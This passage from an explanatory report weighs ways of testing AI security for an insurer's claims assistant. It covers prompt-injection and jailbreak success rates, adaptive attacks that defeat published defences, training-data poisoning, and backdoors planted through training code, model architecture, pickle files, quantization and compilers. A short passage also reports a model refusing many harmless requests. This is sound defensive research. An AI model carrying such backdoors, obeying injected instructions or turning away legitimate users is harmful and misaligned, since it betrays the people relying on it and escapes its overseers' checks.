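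The formula overstates the average when targets differ but repeated attempts on each are independent. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Measuring success directly is safer, with as many attempts as the attacker would realistically get. A stranger can email the insurer hundreds of times, but a contractor who has to plant text in an audited file may get only one chance.

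The 57 percent average also counts every success equally, regardless of how much it matters. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an unknown address to copying out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

### Attacks made for the target

The attempts also have to be good. Many developers test a defence with a fixed collection of old attacks, which Nasr and colleagues regard as badly misleading. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and attacked each with methods adapted to it. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

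For example, two defences that change the wording around untrusted text had let through as few as 1 percent of a benchmark's standard attacks, but the team's automated search got past both more than 95 percent of the time. The success rate of attacks on a model trained to resist prompt injection rose from 2 to 96 percent. The most resistant of four filters failed 71 percent of the time. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

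The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not measure what an attack would cost. So the results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not that a casual one will. The results also complicate the argument that developers should rely on defences outside the model, because the filters in the study ran separately, before or after the model, but were themselves trained models with the same kind of weakness. The study did not test a policy enforced by ordinary software rather than a trained model, like the reference monitor described earlier.

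CAISI saw a similar jump when it tested agents built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and British government testers then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on a held-back set, where the best attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The tasks came from a simulated office, but the attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging applications. This is good evidence that the weakness was largely in the model and would have appeared in other products built on it.

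### Public competitions

Competitions let many people adapt their attacks at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan hosted in March and April 2025, with sponsors including AISI and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, which acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. They won prizes for getting an agent to break its stated rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records.

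More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed into the chat. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced violations in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced violations in nearly all scenarios for most models. Those figures are high partly because the organisers had kept only attacks that had already worked. Larger or more capable models were not consistently safer, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

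*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, which used only indirect attacks and set a harder goal. In most scenarios, attackers had to make the agent take a harmful action and also give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

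The overall success rate again depends on what one counts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions, because participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) also caution, in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, that a rate from one session may not be reproducible, and that rates for applications with different purposes are not comparable unless the test inputs suit each application.

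Within one competition, though, a seventeenfold difference between models helps a company choose which one to build on. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Testers can therefore get a more demanding set of attacks by developing them on the most robust model available to them.

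### Government tests and the 2026 results

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the leading US models. When attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. The announcement is openly political (the commerce secretary used it to declare that "American AI dominates"), so independent confirmation is useful. Struppek and colleagues have since provided some by testing a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested.

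OpenAI's figures for its own models are far lower. In August 2026, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct prompt injections and 3.77 percent of indirect ones (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). By October, GPT-6 Sol was failing on 0.01 percent of direct attacks and 2.87 percent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the two tests are comparable, the failure rate for indirect attacks, which matter most to the insurer, fell by only about a quarter.

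The direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built it because its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, and that it uses the weaknesses GPT-Red finds to improve its models. This is a sensible use of a model test, but a model that has practised against one attacker may do better against that attacker than against a new one. Work by Nasr and colleagues suggests that the difference could be large.

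A model can also have a low failure rate because it refuses too much. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that Beam, an open-weight model released in November, refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. An insurer might prefer a slightly less cautious model to one that turns away nearly a fifth of honest claimants, although its customers' requests would probably differ from those in the test.

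### Whether a deployed product would behave this way

Critics object that model testing measures behaviour no real product would show. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of testing the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In the 2026 competition, participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers would know as much, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

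An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the setting. In Anthropic's tests, reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. No single figure from these tests can serve as the model's overall attack success rate.

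This objection is strong against using a model's score as the probability that a particular product will be breached, but weaker against testing models at all. Any attacker can run an open-weight model without a product's safeguards. Customers who rent a closed model may also get less protection than users of the developer's own product. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than through the programming interface with no system prompt. The insurer would use that interface and write its own instructions, so the less favourable result is the better guide to what it is buying.

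Attackers can sometimes exploit a model's weaknesses despite the safeguards around it. Even with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on, attackers of Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical setting succeeded 57.1 percent of the time by the 200th attempt. The safeguards helped, but they would have had fewer attacks to block if the model itself had resisted more of them.

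## The case for testing the training data

The argument for testing a shared model also applies to training data, because many models learn from the same data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, note that pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web, make up 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open training set, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. If an attacker gets harmful text into Common Crawl, every developer who uses the archive may train on that text.

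It is also much cheaper to delete a bad document before training than to retrain the model afterwards.

Security agencies have taken up this view. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, argues that models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the partners, announced the guidance on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) had already described attacks through training data as extremely hard to detect, and had found no law, policy or standard specifically on data supply chain security.

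### How poisoning works

To plant a backdoor during a model's first training (pretraining), an attacker writes documents that pair a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, with the behaviour he wants. He puts them where a developer's crawler is likely to copy them. Software then extracts the text from the crawled pages and filters out most of it, and the rest joins the training set.

Pretraining adjusts the weights in much the same way as the insurer's fine-tuning, except that the model learns to predict the next token of each text. The attacker has chosen that token in a poisoned document, so training on each one moves the weights slightly towards linking the trigger with the behaviour. Hardly any other document contains the trigger, so the rest of the data does little to weaken that link. The finished model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger.

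An attacker can influence the assistant more directly through its fine-tuning data. The contractor who prepares the insurer's past claims could add letters that contain an unremarkable phrase, each paired with a reply that approves the claim. The training program would treat these as examples of good work. The contractor needs access to the archive, which a stranger doesn't have, but his examples closely resemble the assistant's real job, and there is little later training that might weaken their effect.

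Poisoners may have other aims, such as making a model worse at everything or getting it to favour one brand. The amount of poisoned data they need seems to depend on the aim.

### A share of the data or a number of documents

Early researchers studied whether outsiders could tamper with large training sets. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this, which the NSA guidance summarises. Some data sets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its content before the next developer downloads it. This could cost about $1,000 for many data sets and as little as $60 for some. An attacker could also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the change, and might alter as much as 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia.

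At the time, researchers commonly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, so larger models, which are trained on more data, seemed safer.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, mainly from AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

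Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The aim was to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The team chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without first training the model to follow instructions. They gave the models 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

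The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, but the effect was about the same. The researchers point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean data.

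They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to learn a more harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar pattern across earlier studies, in which a small number of examples, often under 1 percent of the data, decided whether the attack worked. The insurer therefore can't rely on a large archive of honest letters to cancel the effect of the contractor's.

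The figure of 250 is easy to overstate, though. Anthropic's own summary applies it only to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the gibberish backdoor might not have reached a product. When they kept training another model on clean data, a similar backdoor slowly weakened. They also placed the documents in the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's crawler and filters.

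### Harmful actions need more poison

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

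In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 percent for the smallest. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they matched unpoisoned models on tests of ordinary ability. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place in the agent's input, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5 percent.

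A poison rate of 0.1 percent amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4 percent of requests. That might be enough for an attacker with many opportunities, but it is a weak effect for ten times as many documents as in the earlier study. That study's figure of 250 is therefore not a good estimate of how many documents it takes to hijack an agent.

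### Getting past the crawler

Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would reach a training set through comments on web pages. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. They simulated the planting, to avoid posting on real sites, and found that 71.9 percent of planted comments survived text extraction. About 5.5 percent of the pages carrying them then passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

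0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. The attack may be harder than they estimate, because a site's defences against bots don't always show in the saved page. But most of the 190,000 attempts would fail because the page had no comments, and an attacker could skip those pages.

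They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. With 0.1 percent poison, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of this remained after clean instruction training. Larger models kept proportionally less of the effect, whereas in the study by Hu and colleagues larger models were more vulnerable. This may be because later training easily shifts a general preference but leaves unchanged a rule about a trigger that it never mentions. Neither study tested the other's kind of poison, so this is a guess.

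General damage to a model seems to follow yet another rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text after training on a share ε of corrupted tokens. The proportional rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly fitted

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. A simple theory predicts a = 2, in which case halving the share of poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to the importance of rare examples in language data. Either way, the damage falls as the share falls, so adding clean data helps.

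This matters for one piece of the NSA guidance, which suggests adding enough clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. That is reasonable advice against general damage. Against a backdoor it looks much weaker, given that Souly and colleagues saw the same effect in models that read over 20 times more clean data. (The guidance came out five months before their results.)

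### What a test of the data involves

The most obvious test is to read a random sample of the data. Testers judge each item and estimate what share of the whole dataset is bad.

Automated filters check every item. Typical rules remove pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols, and a small trained model scores the rest for quality. These filters remove a lot of text, but they aren't designed to find attacks. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments got through, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with ordinary comments, so the filters hardly distinguished them.

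Duplicate checks look for copies and near-copies, so they would catch a careless attacker who posted the same text everywhere. Hu and colleagues avoided duplicates by having a language model write their documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles. Anomaly checks flag items that are statistically unlike the rest. They would probably do well against the documents in the 250-document study, which contained hundreds of random tokens in a row. They would do less well against Hu and colleagues' most effective documents, which stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a routine note about a software fix. At the largest size, these documents gave the 92.7 percent result, while imitation conversations that were easier to spot gave 3.2 percent.

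The attack that needed very few documents used conspicuous ones, while the other used inconspicuous documents but needed about 500,000 of them for its strongest results. None of these experiments used a tiny number of natural-looking documents to produce a harmful action that reliably survived later training. This is somewhat reassuring, although the research is young and attackers will presumably improve.

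Other checks don't depend on the meaning of the text. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the publisher of a data set lists a hash for each item, a developer can recompute the hashes after downloading and discard any item whose hash differs. This protects against attackers who buy expired domains to replace the content hosted there. The NSA guidance also recommends digital signatures on each revision and an append-only record of where data came from and who changed it. None of this helps if the data was already poisoned when the publisher computed the first hash, and freshly crawled pages have no earlier trusted version to compare with.

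### China's sampling rules

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets numerical targets for checks on training data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a random sample and avoid the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider must check the data again after collection, then filter all of it before training.

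An assessor then takes at least 4,000 random items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video) and has people judge them. At least 96 percent must pass. Automated tools check at least 10 percent of all the data, and 98 percent of that sample must pass.

These checks screen for unlawful and harmful content rather than deliberate poisoning. The standard's list of risks includes incitement to subvert state power, pornography, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and invasion of privacy. In introducing its translation of a draft companion standard on training data, CSET notes that the idea of safety there also includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A document that links a file path to a download command would pass the checks unless it also broke one of these rules.

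The standard deals with backdoors in its requirements for the model. Providers must regularly inspect the model for backdoors and handle any they find, for example by fine-tuning. The assessor checks that the provider has a method and has kept records of using it, but the standard sets no minimum sample or pass rate for these inspections. CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

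A sample of 4,000 is a sensible size for estimating how much of a data set is unlawful. If the true share is 4 percent, the estimate will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of it, whether the set has a million items or a billion. But a sample that size can miss poisoned items, because an attacker needs to poison only a tiny share of the data.

### The chance of drawing a poisoned document

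Suppose that a data set has N documents, of which k are poisoned, and a tester reads a random sample of n. If the sample is a small part of the whole, the formula for repeated attacks also gives the approximate chance that it includes at least one poisoned document:

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 has a 1 percent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 percent chance, the tester needs a sample of about 3N/k documents, where N is the total number of documents and k is the number poisoned. That is about 1.2 million documents here. At one minute each, they would take 20,000 hours to read, or about ten years for one full-time employee.

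| Documents in the data set | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes one of 250 poisoned documents | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Almost 100% | 240 |
| 1 million | 63% | 12,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1.2 million |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 120 million |

The first row might describe the insurer's fine-tuning data, which is easy to sample and which staff could read in full. The last two rows are closer to pretraining data. The problem gets worse as data sets grow, because the attacker does not need more than 250 documents to poison a larger set.

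A check can also sample a poisoned document without recognising it. China's automated check would cover 10 million of the 100 million documents, including about 25 of the poisoned ones, but tools that look for banned content are not designed to detect poisoning. Even if they flagged all 25, the data would still pass, because a 98 percent pass rate allows 200,000 failures among 10 million items.

### Searching the data and controlling its sources

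People who favour testing data can reply that testers should search for rare poison by computer instead of reading a random sample. A computer can search every document, and a search aimed at a particular kind of attack should do much better than a person reading a sample.

The evidence for this is mixed. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, such as images with captions, that compares items using relationships across the whole data set. It found at least 90 percent of the poison in each of 19 poisoned data sets, while three other filters averaged between 7.4 and 46.9 percent. But *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones in a set of mathematics problems. Most configurations of the filters it tried found none of the poisoned examples, and even the best missed most of them. These examples read like ordinary,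 relevant question-and-answer pairs, as the contractor's letters would.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to find nearly all of the poison. This seems too strict if each document takes the attacker some effort. If a filter removes 90 percent of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 surviving documents has to get 2,500 to the filter. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, this means trying about 1.9 million web pages instead of 190,000, with a greater risk that someone notices. Developers can also tolerate false alarms, at least in pretraining. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of 100 million documents, the developer can discard all one million without reading them.

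A more serious problem is that the searcher has to know roughly what to look for. Many legitimate software guides tell readers to download and run a program, so the command in the agent experiment isn't suspicious by itself. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which a model learned a planted response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for that prompt would have found nothing.

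Controlling the sources avoids some of this difficulty, because the developer doesn't have to recognise poisoned data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Removing comments would block the attack route they studied, but it would also remove some honest discussion. For crawled data, the NSA guidance suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to compromise many of them.

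The insurer can check its own letters even more effectively by recording who added each one and comparing the decisions in the training copy with the payments in its accounts. The comparison would reveal any letter that the contractor had paired with a false approval, whatever trigger phrase it contained. If a tester happens to find one poisoned letter and can see from the records that the contractor supplied it, the insurer can remove everything else he supplied.

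Source records can't show that a trusted source is honest, and they are of little use to a company like the insurer, which cannot see the pretraining data behind its model. The NSA guidance advises customers to ask for a formal certification that a model's training data contains no data known to be compromised. Such a certification is worth having, but it doesn't cover poisoned data that nobody has discovered.

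Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions, for example with a reference monitor, the more practical defence because no one can guarantee clean data. A rule against running programs from unknown servers could block their backdoor even if no one had found the documents that caused it.

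## The case for checking the training code, model files and build records

The insurer could read every letter in its claim archive, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoored assistant. Someone might have altered the training code or published a harmful file under the name of a well-known model. People who want to test the learning algorithm point out that clean data doesn't protect against this. They usually extend the test to the files that training produces and to the build records, which document how those files were made and from what.

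*A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) gives the data and the algorithm equal weight. Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, argues that defenders need to know where their data comes from, what the algorithm should be doing, and whether it is doing it.

### Training code with a second goal

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, so anyone who controls the code that computes the loss can control what the model learns. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) demonstrates an attack that changes only that code. The attacker, who might contribute code to a public library, never sees the victim's data, the training run or the finished model.

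Normal code compares the model's answers with the correct labels. The altered code also copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies and gives them the label that the attacker wants. It then returns a combined loss:

ℓ = α₀ · ℓ_main + α₁ · ℓ_backdoor

Here ℓ_main is the ordinary loss, ℓ_backdoor is the loss on the copies, and α₀ and α₁ are coefficients that add up to 1. The attacker can't choose good coefficients in advance, so his code recalculates them during training to keep either loss from dominating. The rest of the program reduces the combined loss as it would any other. The poisoned copies exist only in the computer's memory, so a check of the stored data would not find them.

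The researchers trained a classifier from scratch on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its accuracy was 65.3 percent with or without the attack, but the attacked model labelled photographs containing a certain pattern of nine pixels as hens 99 percent of the time. In another experiment, an attacked model that rated film reviews classified 98 percent of reviews mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The insurer's equivalent might be a model that approves any claim mentioning a particular garage, which a fraudster who owned the garage could exploit without inserting an odd phrase into a letter.

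Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov agree that code review can find this kind of attack, but at the time, the automated tests in three popular libraries checked only the dimensions of the loss, not its value. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) cites a survey in which ordinary users often adopted other people's code without inspecting it and mainly checked how well the resulting model performed, a check the hen classifier would have passed.

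Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also suggest an automatic check. The second loss requires an extra pass through the model, which changes the computational graph, a record of the operations the program performs. An expert could approve and sign the correct graph, and the training program could compare its own graph with the signed one at every step. This works only if the attacker can't also alter the signed graph or the comparison software.

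Later researchers used altered training code to steal data. The 2024 work on membership inference made it possible to tell from a model whether a particular record was in its training data. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) reconstructed the training data itself, in a setting where many users train a shared model without handing over their records. If the insurer's fine-tuning set included medical reports, the insurer would have to worry about both attacks.

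Someone with ordinary access can also disrupt training without planting a hidden backdoor. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired a worker who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training, according to Fortune (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) later covered the company's lawsuit, which alleged that an intern had sabotaged training by manipulating code. Reviewing who changed the code, and when, would help with both disruption and backdoors.

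### A backdoor in the architecture

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. Developers often copy an architecture from public code and train their own weights, which would remove any backdoor stored in the original weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) shows that a backdoor can be put in the architecture instead.

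The attack adds a connection that carries the raw image to a later layer and applies a fixed calculation to it. In an early version, the calculation is (eᵛ − 1)¹⁰, where v is a pixel's brightness on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). A white pixel gives about 224, mid-grey gives 0 and black gives 0.01. The improved version detects white and black pixels separately and multiplies the results, so only a patch containing both, such as a tiny checkerboard, produces a large number. That number overwhelms the network's normal signals. The calculation has no trainable weights, so training can't change it.

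On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the altered model was 80.2 percent accurate on normal images and 10.0 percent accurate on images with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing. An unaltered model scored 81.4 and 77.8 percent on the same two sets. The researchers then discarded all the weights and retrained the altered architecture to recognise celebrities' faces. The checkerboard still reduced its accuracy to chance, whereas two conventional backdoors had disappeared.

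This form of the attack can ruin an answer, but the attacker can't choose what the wrong answer will be. It needs a direct path from input to output, which a reviewer can look for in the architecture's code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues warn that the path is harder to spot when software has designed the network, because such networks are already irregular. A later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), describes a more worrying version that can leak or manipulate other users' outputs when the model processes their requests in the same batch.

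### Model files that run programs

Loading some model files can compromise a computer before the model produces any output. Many developers have saved their models in pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the computer follows them when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction to run their own program.

In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models containing malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The site's scanner had not flagged either one. A ReversingLabs researcher told CyberScoop that the scanner first checked that a pickle file was valid and only then searched it for dangerous code. But software that opens a pickle file runs each instruction as it reads the file. If the file was broken after a malicious instruction, the instruction would still run,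 but the scanner could miss it. Hugging Face removed the models, and the scanner's developers improved its handling of broken files.

ReversingLabs thought the two models looked more like a trial of the technique than a real campaign. A case from the following year looks less innocent. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a file disguised as a well-known Chinese language model. The file was only 10 kilobytes, far too small to hold one. It was downloaded 108 times within three days of its upload on 27 March.

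Scanning also does little good if nobody acts on the result. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) found another malicious model in May that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but anyone could still download. Refusing pickle files is probably safer than relying on scans. Formats such as safetensors store the weights without executable instructions, but they don't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

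### Models that change when someone compresses them

Companies often compress a model before using it, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The usual method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. If the compressed format allowed only multiples of 0.1, for example, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 would become 0.3. An attacker can exploit this freedom, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, showed in three steps:

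1. Fine-tune a model to misbehave.
2. Calculate the range within which each weight can move without changing its rounded value.
3. Train the misbehaviour out of the full-precision model, keeping every weight within its range.

The published model behaves well, but compressing it gives exactly the same malicious model as before step 3. The researchers applied this attack to models that write code and measured how often the code was free of four kinds of security flaw.

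| Model | Secure code, original | Secure code, altered model | Secure code, altered model after 8-bit compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |

In three of the four cases, the altered model looked safer than the original until someone compressed it. Adding a little random noise to Phi-2's weights before compression raised its score from 18.5 to 97.5 percent with almost no loss of ability, but ten times as much noise ruined its coding.

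These were small models, and the attack covered only simple rounding methods. Researchers have since removed several of its limits. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended it to nine variants of GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outsider doesn't know which compression method a victim will use and can only aim at common defaults. This is only a partial obstacle. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues built attacks that also succeeded 40 to 78 percent of the time, across three test tasks, with other 4-bit compression tools that the team had not used in building them. The team altered only an adapter, a small add-on file that customises a model. One adapter that was supposed to block unsafe requests wrongly passed 7 percent of the targeted requests before compression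 and 71 percent after one common method.

Compilation, which translates a model into fast code for a particular chip, gives attackers a similar opportunity. Compilers reorder arithmetic, and because computers round their results, (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built six models that amplify these differences. The backdoor trigger did nothing before compilation and worked every time afterwards, even though the compilers were official and unmodified.

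The natural defence is to test the model in the form that will run. Li and colleagues tested each adapter on the same labelled examples before and after compression, and rejected it if too many right answers became wrong. This caught the malicious adapters in 99 to 100 percent of trials and rejected harmless ones in at most 4 percent. The result is encouraging, but these attacks changed decisions on whole categories of ordinary input, which the examples covered. The test would probably have missed a backdoor that needed a secret phrase.

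### What a signature proves

People who favour checking files and records also want developers to sign their models, so that customers can detect tampering. The process has four steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the release and lists the hashes.
2. The developer signs the list with a private key, which nobody else should have.
3. The insurer downloads the files, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.
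4. The insurer checks the signature with the developer's public key. If someone has changed the list, this check fails.

If both checks pass, the insurer knows that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. To conclude that the developer signed them, the insurer must have got the public key from a source it trusts and must assume that nobody has stolen the private key. These checks would stop the impostor who uploaded the fake Qwen2 model, provided that users insisted on a signature from the real developer.

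The signature doesn't show what happened before step 1. If altered code planted a backdoor during training, an honest developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored weights. The signature also doesn't show how the files will behave in use. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) loaded byte-identical weights into two copies of an agent, one at full precision and one with 4-bit compression. The first behaved normally, while the second carried out the attacker's action in every test. Both would have passed the same signature check. If the insurer saves a compressed copy of the model, that copy has a new hash, so the developer's signature no longer covers it.

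### Lists of components and repeatable builds

An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a system, such as its datasets, base model, adapters and software libraries, with a version and preferably a hash for each. It is most useful after something goes wrong. On 30 April 2026, the company behind PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, announced that at least one released version contained malicious code, apparently designed to steal passwords and other credentials (GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pytorch-Lightning package* reproduces the notice). A company with a good list could quickly check whether it had used an affected version. But the list may be wrong or incomplete if the supplier is dishonest or does not know everything that went into the system.

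A reproducible build offers stronger evidence. Someone repeats the process with the recorded code, data and settings, and checks that the resulting files are identical. This could reveal that a developer's published code did not produce the published model. Training is hard to reproduce exactly because, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with sources of randomness. Few customers could afford to repeat a large training run anyway. Simple compression is much easier to repeat. However, if the recorded training code contains a backdoor, an exact rebuild will contain it too. Egashira and colleagues' attack relies on the victim compressing the model correctly, so repeating the compression would not expose it.

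### A perfect record of a vulnerable model

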